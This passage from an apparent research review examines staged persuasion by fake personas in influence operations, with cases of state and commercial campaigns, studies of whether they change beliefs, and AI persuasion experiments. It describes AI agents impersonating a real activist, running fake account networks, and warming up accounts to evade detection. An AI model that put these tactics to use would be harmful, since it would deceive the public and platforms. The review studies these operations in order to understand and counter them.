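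About a quarter of those posts mentioned Ireland, and almost half were about Palestine, Israel and Iran. The remaining quarter was mostly motivational quotes, pictures of nature and references to other conflicts, so less than a quarter of the posts were harmless. While posting about politics, the personas also reposted some ordinary local items, such as Northern Ireland's first minister congratulating pupils on their exam results and the hip hop group Kneecap thanking fans for coming to a concert.

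O'Connor's data end more than three weeks before the strikes but already contain plenty of open support for Iran. In the five days before 3 January 2026, the anniversary of the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, the four accounts praised him 48 times. From 28 to 30 December they posted about nothing else. The accounts had also promoted Khamenei in June and July 2025. On 4 January, the day after US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, they began posting "#FreeMaduro" with Spanish hashtags. Anyone who followed "Niamh" for her views on Irish unity had therefore seen her take up foreign causes in response to events several times before the war.

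That makes the date of the switch less definite than the 2026 study suggests. February may have been when the operators dropped most other subjects, after months of occasionally pushing Iran's case. Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, describes a similar episode in June 2025. A set of fake profiles stopped posting after an attack on Iran's power supply and returned 16 days later, with the same personas, to praise Iran and mock the West. Cyabra has a commercial interest in such discoveries, but the timing fits O'Connor's finding about that summer.

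By March 2026, X had suspended two of the four accounts. The other two had changed their names, claimed to be Scottish independence activists in Edinburgh, and were sharing footage of Iranian drone strikes. This is the misleading repurposing that Elmas and colleagues looked for on Twitter, and the same operators seem to have controlled these accounts before and after the change. However, each persona had at most a few hundred followers, so there was almost no audience to deceive. More than 2,000 of the posts carried the hashtag of a popular Turkish television drama, which might have put them in front of strangers but was unlikely to persuade people in Belfast that the author lived nearby.

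Researchers also disagree about how much AI had to do with these accounts. O'Connor cites an OpenAI investigation that found the network's operators asking ChatGPT, in Persian, for batches of comments in English and Spanish, which the personas then posted. OpenAI reported banning those users in June 2025, and the Belfast accounts were among those it identified. Murray and Linvill, looking at the wider network nine months later, saw no sign that a language model had written the posts, and noticed small errors of the kind people make. Both findings could be right, since the operators may have stopped using ChatGPT after the ban. Or the AI-written posts may not have looked AI-written, in which case a company's own logs would be better evidence than any reading of the posts.

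### Winning over a platform or a person

An operator who posts a sunset photo may be trying to get past a platform's detection systems or to win over the people who see it. One way to tell which is to ask what the operation would have lost if no people had seen the early posts.

Spamouflage, the Chinese network named for "spam" and "camouflage", would have lost very little, since almost nobody outside the network responded to its landscape pictures. The Belfast personas posted similar pictures, but they also replied to real activists and reposted them, which suggests their operators wanted people to notice. Their nature images may still have been camouflage, since an account can use some posts to attract people and others to get past a spam filter.

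Investigators usually have to guess an operation's purpose from its posts, but AI companies sometimes have better evidence because operators describe what they want when they ask a model to build it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence cases in which people used Claude, the company's AI model. In one, Anthropic traced a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and put each one through a warm-up period before use to make it appear real.

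Anthropic lists this feature among others for evading detection, and the rest of the design suggests that it was aimed mainly at the platform's systems. Customers could set how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and one request was for a million views for the sitting prime minister. The fake accounts could supply those views without having friends, as long as they stayed active long enough. A voter might later see the inflated count and think the politician is popular, without having encountered any of the thousand personas. Anthropic found no evidence that the material spread into real communities.

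A second case is harder to classify. Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T, a commercial surveillance company, and found that the user had been generating posts for more than 255 invented people. Some were meant to pass as supporters of the Iranian government and others as opponents. Journalists had earlier obtained an S2T brochure that offered fake accounts for getting into private WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Anthropic suggests the posts might have been a "credibility layer" to help targets trust those accounts when contacted by them. If so, this was preparation for staged persuasion, or for something closer to espionage. But the project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used the personas on real targets.

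Meta has described the best recent example of early contact aimed at people. In March 2026 it removed an Iranian network which, by Tuquero's count, comprised 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook pages. Its personas included an American political scientist, a women's rights activist and a satirical cartoonist, all with detailed life stories. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, Meta found that the personas built relationships with American users first and introduced political messages gradually, while a second layer of accounts amplified their posts. This supports the first part of the case for staged persuasion, that friendly contact came before steering. It doesn't show whether that contact made users more receptive to the political messages.

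Another Iranian network, which Meta removed in August 2026, seems to have posted political content from the start. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the network used AI and shared memes attacking Republicans from accounts posing as everyday Americans. The Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, cites Meta's figure of about 79,400 followers for the network's Instagram accounts in *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*. Some of those followers may be fake or inattentive, but the network still seems to have built a sizeable audience while arguing openly about American politics, as the Internet Research Agency's partisan accounts had done ten years earlier.

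### Trust taken from someone else

Building trust takes time, and some operators avoid the wait by using trust that another person or institution has already earned.

The clearest case in Anthropic's collection involves the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement. Anthropic linked a network of Claude users to the group and identified at least four of them as employees of the official media of the group's political wing. It couldn't establish how far the leadership directed the users. The users shared an AI agent, a model set up to carry out tasks with tools and stored instructions. The agent kept long-term memory files, so it could keep producing material in the same style without a person guiding each session.

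Part of the network ran Instagram accounts whose first posts deliberately left out the MEK's name, so that its propaganda would look like neutral news. This resembles the early stage of staged persuasion, but according to Anthropic's description, the accounts hid who was making the argument, whereas the owner of the town page in the first section held back the argument about the war itself for eight months. A reader of the MEK accounts could have been getting the group's message from the first day. Hiding a sponsor is deceptive, and it may well help persuasion if the audience dislikes the sponsor, but it isn't the same as starting with harmless contact.

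The same network also impersonated a real activist. The operators copied his Telegram account, had the agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn how he wrote, and told it in Persian that it was now the activist. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize the account was AI-assisted. The network analysed about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The impersonating accounts once sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time.

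The contacts had known the activist, perhaps for years, so the news and opinions sent in his name could have felt like part of a long relationship. Their earlier, harmless contact with him was genuine, and the operators didn't have to create it. This makes the case a serious example of an AI system using existing trust, though a poor example of one earning it. A human impostor could have done the same with a few people, but imitating one man in many conversations, while remembering what each person had said, would normally take several skilled writers. Anthropic gives no evidence on whether the contacts changed their minds or acted on what the agent told them.

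AI can also let operators approach people whose language they don't speak. In a separate surveillance case, Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking operator with no Arabic using Claude over several days to recruit people in Syria who might report on Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and advised on whether the deception sounded right. It refused some requests, including one to create fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was probably a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator offered payment, so the recruits may have had reasons to cooperate that had little to do with trust.

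Institutions can lend credibility too. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who were promoting a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a website with a street address in Israel, a long list of distinguished experts, and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia and criticized Western countries. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles credited to the experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) that researchers on the list denied any affiliation.

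The copied scholarship, most of which had no obvious bearing on Russia, made the institute's site look like a place where serious people publish. It served roughly the same purpose as photographs of a foggy bridge on a town page. But a visitor didn't have to read any of the scholarship before reaching the index. The harmless articles and the slanted reports appeared side by side, and just a glance at the list of authors might make the reports look respectable. This method can create credibility without building a relationship with the same visitor over weeks.

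ChatGPT played a modest part in this. The operators used it to write social media posts promoting the site and friendly replies to real writers on Substack. Many of the replies asked the writers to follow the institute. OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the site. The institute's own accounts had few subscribers, but Telegram channels connected to the operation generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 each.

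A second Russian front went further and commissioned real research. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that the center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local people who, as far as OpenAI can tell, did their research in good faith and did not know that Russians were in charge. Much of what the center published was their original work. The wider operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. A study of Indian migrants in South America has little to do with that aim, and a reader who checked it might have found nothing wrong with it.

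Some fronts skip the harmless content. Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Among other things, it added a political angle to stories that had none.

### Agents that run the whole campaign

In most of these cases, people still decided what to say and used a model to help say it. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a September 2026 New York Times investigation, US officials described other campaigns in which AI agents handled every stage, from creating fake accounts to coordinating what those accounts said. The agents ran on Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Investigators traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

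One of the firms, IntelEye, ran about a thousand accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of the Israeli elections. Its co-founder Maor Sellek disputes that this was an influence campaign. He told the Times that IntelEye was doing defensive research into how people could misuse such models, and that it had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about a thousand worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, but he said they didn't do it very well.

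Even so, the number of accounts shows how automation lowers the cost of a persona. At the Internet Research Agency's rate of about ten Twitter accounts per employee, a thousand accounts would have required a hundred employees. An agent can post about the weather every morning for a year, even in a language its owner doesn't speak. The long harmless stage used to be the expensive part of staged persuasion, because operators had to pay wages before they gained any influence, and agents ought to make it much cheaper.

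None of the agent-run campaigns in this reporting seems to have built trust with harmless content first. The agents opened accounts and quickly filled them with false material about politics and current events. IntelEye bought its accounts, which saves an operator the work of creating them and may also provide an existing history. Operators have practical reasons to hurry. A campaign aimed at an election has to work before the vote, and the longer an operator waits, the more likely a platform is to delete the account before it is used. Clients may also prefer results they can count, like the artificial views on the Malaysian dashboard, to a slow gain in trust that is hard to measure.

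So far, AI has changed how influence operations are produced more clearly than it has changed their sequence. DiResta (2026) similarly argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, while their effect on public opinion remains in question. Anthropic found that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement, but it often catches operations before they have had time to find an audience, when even a patient campaign would look like a failure.

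The published cases may also leave out the operators most likely to be patient. Anthropic and OpenAI can read what people ask their models to do, which is how Anthropic knew that the Malaysian accounts had a warm-up period. An operator who runs a downloaded model on private machines leaves no such record with any AI company. Researchers would then have only the posts to study, and a well-run persona's posts contain very little evidence of an operation during the harmless stage.

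## Do these operations change what their audiences believe?

Researchers have mostly found no change in belief among the people these operations reached. The strongest studies cover the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts, and they make it unlikely that those accounts changed many Americans' opinions by much. They are much weaker evidence about staged persuasion, because none separates people who followed an account before it began steering beliefs from people who happened to see one of its political posts.

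### What a follower count leaves out

People who study these operations disagree on what "impact" means. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* leaves open whether to judge it by online reach, real-world outcomes, or shifts in attitudes and behaviour. At least four things are worth distinguishing. Reach is how many people see a post, and engagement is how many like, share or reply to it. Retention is whether an audience stays and keeps reading after the switch. Belief change is the difference between what people think after seeing the posts and what they would have thought without them. SKEMA Publika's *Maps without destinations* (2026) argues that platform metrics only become meaningful when they help to estimate belief change.

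Suppose the invented town page has 10,000 followers when it publishes its first post about the war. About 4,000 of them muted the page or stopped using Facebook months ago but still count as followers. Facebook shows the post to 1,500 people, and 90 like it. Some of the 90 like everything the page posts, and others already agreed with the post. The page could display 10,000 followers without having changed anyone's mind.

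### Contact with the agency's accounts in 2017

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) were the first to compare people's opinions before and after contact, in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*. They reused surveys from a different experiment, in which the polling firm YouGov had questioned 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October and November 2017. All of the respondents visited Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter then gave the researchers the identities of 4,256 agency accounts, so they could see which respondents had interacted with one. They counted likes, retweets and follows, as well as cases where someone a respondent followed had mentioned an agency account.

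About 19% of the respondents had interacted with the agency at some point. To measure change, Bail and colleagues left out anyone whose first interaction came before the first survey. That left 44 people who first interacted between the two surveys and 1,106 who had not interacted. The researchers compared the groups on six outcomes:

- how warmly people felt toward the other party
- how unhappy they would be to have its members as relatives, friends or colleagues
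- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their answers to ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

Interaction had no significant effect on any of the six.

With only 44 people in the group, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. In a simple comparison with 1,106 others, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 0.3 standard deviations in either direction (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread). An effect was also harder to find at that time because Twitter had suspended many agency accounts earlier in 2017, and the number active on a typical day had fallen from about 300 to 100.

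Bail and colleagues therefore ran a second test over a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018. It included 213 people who had interacted with the agency at least once and 67 who had done so three or more times. The people with the most interactions hadn't become significantly more polarized either, although repeated contact might be expected to matter if familiarity builds trust. However, the only outcome available was a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. Someone could lose faith in elections, or decide not to vote, without moving on that scale.

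### Exposure during the 2016 campaign

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) had better data on the election itself. YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts, everything the accounts these people followed had posted over eight months, and looked for tweets from agency accounts. They counted a tweet as an exposure if it would have appeared in a person's timeline, but couldn't tell whether the person had read it.

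One percent of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent's timeline contained no posts from the agency. The average respondent's contained about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

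Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their views more. Respondents gave their positions on eight issues, such as a border wall with Mexico, from 0 to 100. They also placed themselves on an ideological scale and said where they thought Trump and Clinton stood. More exposure wasn't associated with a shift toward Trump's positions or with seeing the candidates as further apart. The estimated associations averaged 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations.

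A result may fail to reach statistical significance only because the study was too small, so the researchers also used equivalence tests to determine how large an effect the data could rule out. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

Trump's estimated vote was 0.18 percentage points lower under the exposure people actually had than under none, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. A broader measure, which counted people who abandoned their preferred candidate for a third party or didn't vote, also showed no meaningful relationship with exposure.

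Most of these exposures came from retweets by ordinary accounts, which made up 75–80% of the total by election day. So a typical exposed person had not chosen to follow "Jenna Abrams" or any other persona, and may not have noticed who wrote the tweet. Eady and colleagues repeated their analysis using whether a respondent followed at least one agency account, and got effectively the same results. This check comes closest in the study to testing staged persuasion, because a follower could at least get used to a persona. But it groups people who followed a partisan account for its politics with people who followed a harmless one, and it doesn't account for what they had seen before the political posts.

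### More tweets about Trump

One study did find changes after contact. In *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact*, Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues (2021) identified 837,688 users whom agency accounts had mentioned, replied to or retweeted, rather than starting from a survey. They focused on the 15,929 who had received all three kinds of contact. Removing likely bots, people who mostly didn't write in English, and accounts with missing data left 4,895 users. They compared each person's tweets in the six months before the first contact with those in the six months after.

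The users tweeted more after contact and mentioned both presidential candidates more often. Users with fewer than 5,000 followers who had replied to or mentioned an agency account went from an average of 430 tweets a month to 580. Among the larger accounts that had responded, mentions of Trump's account rose from about 10 a month to 31. Three of the four groups also became slightly more negative in tone. The largest significant fall was from 0.023 to 0.015 on a scale from −1 to 1.

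Dutta and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the agency caused these changes, with good reason. The agency made more first contacts in 2015 than in any other year, and Trump entered the race that June. Someone first contacted in the summer of 2015 would probably have tweeted more about Trump by Christmas even if no Russian account had replied to them. The agency also chose whom to contact. If its operators looked for people who were becoming more active in politics, those people's activity would have kept rising anyway. The same problem affects the finding that people who answered the agency generally changed more, because people who answer strangers about politics may already be getting more involved.

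A good comparison group could have dealt with some of this. Dutta and colleagues collected 8,023 other Twitter users by starting from four accounts and following the chain of their followers. These users also mentioned the candidates more as the election approached. But because these users had no date of first contact, the researchers couldn't compare them with the contacted users before and after that date. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that a better baseline would have been people who tweeted about similar subjects without any contact from the agency.

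Even if contact had caused the changes, they wouldn't necessarily be changes in belief. The software scored tweets by whether their language was positive or negative, so a supporter attacking a newspaper on Trump's behalf would lower the score. When the researchers read a sample of negative tweets mentioning Trump, most of the hostility was aimed at his opponents.

### What 37 million people saw

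Both Twitter studies of attitudes had to estimate what people saw. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, instead used Meta's records, in which a Facebook post counts as viewed once it has been on a person's screen for a quarter of a second. The study covers 49 networks that Meta removed for deceptive behaviour. Thirteen had strategic aims, mostly political, and the other 36 apparently used politics to make money, for example by drawing people to websites with advertising.

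Together the networks reached about 37 million American adults on Facebook, or 15% of its active users, and 3 million on Instagram. The networks run for money reached more people on Facebook (27.7 million) than the political ones (15.3 million). Three networks accounted for over 70% of everyone reached, while eight had fewer than 1,000 viewers each on Facebook.

The network with the widest reach was run by Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative organization Turning Point USA. Its accounts reached 1.3 million people directly, but 13 million saw its posts because users unconnected to the operation had reshared them. Stanford University quotes Jennifer Pan, a senior researcher on the study, as saying that networks need ordinary users to share their content to reach very large audiences. Many of the people reached therefore received the posts from a friend or a familiar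 page. Their trust in that sender may have made the posts more persuasive, but the operation hadn't built that trust.

People who saw any of this content on Facebook also saw little of it, an average of fewer than five pieces in about eight months. Among survey participants who saw some of it in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed.

Appel and colleagues used data from 72,962 volunteers to test whether exposure affected people. They decided in advance to study only networks that at least 500 volunteers had seen between two surveys. Two networks qualified, one from Kosovo and one from North Macedonia, both run to make money. Volunteers who had seen their posts were worse at telling true information from false and clicked on more partisan news. These differences largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the volunteers'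 prior characteristics, including their politics, media habits and trust in the news.

A few small relationships remained, but they don't form a clear pattern. For example, people who engaged with the North Macedonian network had slightly more faith in the election's legitimacy than similar people who didn't. Appel and colleagues warn against treating any of the results as evidence that the networks did or didn't have an effect, because unmeasured differences between people could easily have produced them.

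The Kosovo network's operators had taken over a comedy page on Facebook and used it to post political memes and links to articles copied from Fox News. Anyone who had followed the page for its jokes went through something very like the switch in staged persuasion, although the hijackers hadn't built that audience themselves. The network reached more than 10 million people, about 3.6 million of them directly. In one part of the analysis, 3,761 volunteers had seen its posts. But Appel and colleagues didn't compare the page's old followers with people who saw its memes through a reshare, so the study can't show whether the jokes made any difference.

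### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Investigators rarely have surveys or a platform's private records, and they often have to judge an operation while it is still running. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed a method for this situation, which uses only evidence that outsiders can observe. It places an operation in one of six categories according to how far its content has travelled. The examples from the town page are invented:

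| Category | What has happened | How the town page could get there |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content spreads in one community on one platform | Followers share the war posts with each other on Facebook |
| Two | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one | Residents also share the posts on Instagram, or a Facebook group for veterans picks them up |
| Three | It spreads in several communities on several platforms | Veterans and students share the posts on Facebook, Instagram and X |
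| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A national newspaper repeats the page's claims |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for parliament quotes the posts in a speech |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | The government cuts its aid, or a post urges people to attack a recruiting office |

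Investigators can use the scale to compare operations quickly without knowing their goals. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that they can also do this without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. The scale therefore can't show whether anyone changed their mind. If a candidate quoted an operation's false claim to a crowd that already believed it, the operation would be in Category Five without having persuaded anyone. The town page would still be in Category One if it spent five years winning over half the town but its posts never left Facebook.

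*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a similar criticism. It argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but has limits for those that don't need wide exposure. An operator who spends a month gaining one official's confidence would score very low, because the scale measures spread. The paper quotes Anthropic's April 2025 call for additional measures centred on "relationship building and community integration", and proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI.

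Anthropic found that most of the content it traced drew little or no genuine engagement, and its 2026 ratings on this scale fit that finding. It put both the Malaysian election platform and the French agency's fake news sites in Category Two because their material appeared in several places but hadn't spread to real communities.

A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four. It broadcast pro-Russian material every day on a radio station in Bangui, the capital, and local news outlets carried some of it. According to investigators Anthropic cites, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had created and funded the station. The operation therefore rated high partly because Russians already had a radio station, and the rating may not mean that independent journalists found the content convincing. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media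 distributed the content. Some of the other operations may have rated low partly because Anthropic stopped them early.

### What the null results rule out

Sceptics about influence operations can point to evidence that political persuasion often fails. Bail and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 49 field experiments that found an average effect of zero for campaign contact in US general elections. Eady and colleagues cite an experiment in which targeted political advertisements moved people's policy views by about 0.01 standard deviations. If American campaigns with large budgets struggle to change minds, foreigners posing as Americans should find it at least as hard. Their posts are also a tiny part of what people see. Even among people who interacted with the Internet Research Agency, those interactions made up an average of 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

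One reply is that the studies mostly measured people whose views had little room to move. In the survey by Bail and colleagues, the people most likely to interact with the agency already followed mainly political accounts from their own side. A strong Republican who rates a border wall at 95 out of 100 can increase that rating by only five points. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* notes that this kind of selection distorts estimates of the effect of the agency's posts.

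The agency's posts reached people who already agreed with them, which is a good reason to doubt that they changed beliefs in 2016. The same posts might still work on less committed readers, whom an operator might hope to attract with jokes or photographs of the town. The agency may not have reached many such readers, since its harmless accounts on Twitter drew far fewer replies than its political ones.

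Small effects are also hard to detect. The limit of 0.2 standard deviations in the study by Eady and colleagues is twenty times the effect of the advertisements they cite. If changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, that limit would allow a shift of up to 5 points, as large as the added effect of prior contact in the invented example from the first section. Even a small effect can matter in a close election. The top of the interval for votes, a gain of 0.78 points for Trump, is almost the same as his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. But Clinton would also have needed other states with wider margins, and the central estimate was slightly in her favour.

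The studies' most serious limitation for assessing staged persuasion is that they average over everyone exposed. Suppose one exposed person in fifty had followed a persona for months before it turned to politics, and its political posts then shifted that person's views by half a standard deviation, a very large effect. If nobody else's views changed, the average would shift by only 0.01 standard deviations. Neither Bail and colleagues nor Eady and colleagues could have detected a change that small. Both also treated a tweet about music and a tweet about immigration as the same kind of contact.

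Both studies were also limited to Twitter, while the agency did most of its slower community-building on Facebook and Instagram. An operation can have effects that neither study measured. Eady and colleagues suggest that the agency's largest effect may have come from Americans believing it had succeeded, which could have made them trust elections less.

The null results are therefore good evidence against the claim that the agency's tweets caused large shifts in opinion across American Twitter in 2016. They are also a reason to doubt that millions of views mean millions of people persuaded. They don't rule out a small average effect, or a large one among a few long-standing followers, but they aren't evidence for either.

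## Does friendly contact beforehand make later persuasion stronger?

Friendly contact can make people like a persuader and sometimes trust them more, but there is little evidence that it makes an AI system's later arguments more persuasive. None of the AI experiments described here has all four groups needed to calculate the added effect of prior contact. They do show that chatbots can persuade strangers within minutes, mostly by making many factual claims, and that this effect falls by about half when people learn the chatbot's goal.

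### Four ways it could work

The best-established mechanism is source credibility. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students the same articles attributed to different sources. Some students read that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written an article on atomic submarines, while others read that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. A net 23% of students moved toward an article's position when the source was trustworthy, compared with 6.6% when it was untrustworthy. Four weeks later the gap had closed. Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of research found that credible sources usually persuade more. But Hovland and Weiss used sources with existing reputations, whereas an operator has to build a reputation for an invented persona.

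People also tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times each, and people rated the ones they had seen more often more favorably. Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Montoya and colleagues' 2017 meta-analysis found that liking rises at first and then falls as exposure continues. Eight months of bridge photographs might make residents like the town page more without making them more likely to believe its posts about a war.

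Agreeing to something small may also make people readier to agree to something large. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser had someone ask Californian householders to display a small sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, a second person asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn, and 76% agreed, compared with 17% of householders who had received no earlier request. Trust in the first person can't explain the difference, because a different person made the second request. One common explanation is that people who agree to the small request begin to see themselves as supporters of the cause. Beaman and colleagues' 1983 meta-analysis found a much smaller average effect. An operator could exploit the effect by asking followers to sign a harmless petition, but followers who only look at photographs haven't agreed to anything.

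Finally, audiences can become attached to a media figure who doesn't know they exist. Horton and Wohl named this parasocial interaction in a 1956 essay about radio and television performers, not in an experiment. It is hard to tell from surveys whether the attachment persuades people, since fans may feel close to a presenter because they already agreed with them.

*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) summarizes the elaboration likelihood model, which holds that people who are motivated and able to think about a message judge its arguments. Others rely on superficial cues, such as how attractive the speaker is, and the opinions they form that way tend to be less stable. A familiar or well-liked source can be such a cue. If it is, building trust first should help most with people who are only half paying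 attention, and its effect on them should fade.

### The risk that followers notice

People also resist persuasion once they recognize it. Friestad and Wright's 1994 persuasion knowledge model describes how people use their knowledge of persuaders' tactics to cope with attempts to persuade them. A follower of the town page who sees its first war post may wonder what the page is for and discount the post. They may also begin to doubt the photographs.

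A sudden change of subject should therefore carry a greater risk of a negative added effect than a gradual one, because followers are more likely to notice it. The Iranian accounts that went from Scottish independence to war propaganda within about a day took the riskier course. A persona that had always argued about politics would surprise fewer people by taking up a new cause, but its followers would also have had more reason to be wary from the start.

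### Icebreakers, warmth and a good record

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested the effect of having a friendly chat before a persuasive one. They divided 480 people, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, into four equal groups. In every group, an AI persuader argued for healthier eating over five turns. In three groups, a second AI agent called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts. Yuu was either persuaded in the third turn or stayed unconvinced. In two of the three groups with Yuu, participants first had a five-turn icebreaker chat with it about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

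When Yuu, a fellow listener, came to agree with the persuader, participants who had done the icebreaker with Yuu changed their answers about eating habits by 0.43 points more, on a five-point scale, than participants who hadn't. The persuader took no part in the icebreaker. The result suggests that people are more influenced by a fellow listener's change of mind if they have got to know that listener first. An operator with several personas could use this by having one befriend people and another make the argument.

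The icebreaker group didn't do significantly better than people who met the persuader alone. The published differences imply a gap of only about 0.27 points. Yuu's early doubts may have weakened the persuader's case, and the icebreaker may have done little more than make up for that. The icebreaker was also about whichever of the three habits the participant had rated lowest, so it may have made people more open to self-improvement. Adding a group that had an icebreaker with the persuader would have tested staging more directly.

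Friendliness during the argument can even reduce its effect. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK read about an invented city threatened by floods and about experts' advice to set aside money for risks. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it added greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it explained the arguments with analogies from their job or hobbies, a technique called contextualization.

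The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or contextualization alone made people's confidence in the experts fall by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. Adding both made the assistant about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither warmth nor contextualization significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

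Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise and tailoring may have signalled an intent to persuade, which would fit the persuasion knowledge model, but they didn't test this. Using emojis in a discussion of flood barriers is also very different from building a relationship, so the study is better evidence against adding superficial charm to an argument than against months of friendly contact beforehand.

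A persuader could also earn trust by being right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer puzzles about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. Participants in the first experiment, 123 students, learned the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation tested how far participants would follow the adviser after seeing its record.

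In a small version of staged persuasion, the adviser argued for the right answer in four conversations with 24 of these students, then for a wrong answer in the fifth. They moved toward the wrong answer by an estimated 46 points on the study's measure of confidence, compared with 23 points for the 21 students whose adviser had been right half the time. The groups are very small, and the last puzzle was the one each student had felt least sure about, so the difference may not mean much.

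Across the study's four experiments, people relied heavily on AI advisers from the start, and a good record increased that reliance only slightly. A bad record reduced it, but only when people found out the correct answers. People who got that feedback followed helpful advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%, compared with 38% and 48% for people who didn't. If an AI system starts with most of the trust it can get, opening with harmless content can add little more. It may add more for a human persona, since people followed human advisers less often than AI ones (65% against 83%) in the experiment that compared the two. But a helpful record increased reliance on human advisers by less than it increased reliance on AI ones.

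### Weeks of contact, but few measures of persuasion

Most experiments with longer contact have studied attachment and wellbeing. The most detailed is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In its main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking. At the more relationship-seeking settings, it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed interest in a continuing relationship.

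People at first found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants with those versions still reported more sadness when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Attached people may keep replying even if the persona becomes less charming, which could benefit an operator.

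This study's closest result to persuasion is about beliefs in AI consciousness. After a month of talking with relationship-seeking models, people were about 5 points more likely to believe that AI is really conscious than people who talked with relationship-avoiding models. A single conversation produced no significant difference a month later. This shows that repeated contact can change a belief, but the contact wasn't a neutral first stage, because hearing a model talk about its feelings every day gives people reasons, however bad, to think it has them.

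Kirk and colleagues also came close to testing whether warmth helps with political persuasion. They randomly assigned some participants to discuss UK policy debates throughout the month, with models at every level of warmth. Their results don't include whether those participants changed their minds about the policies.

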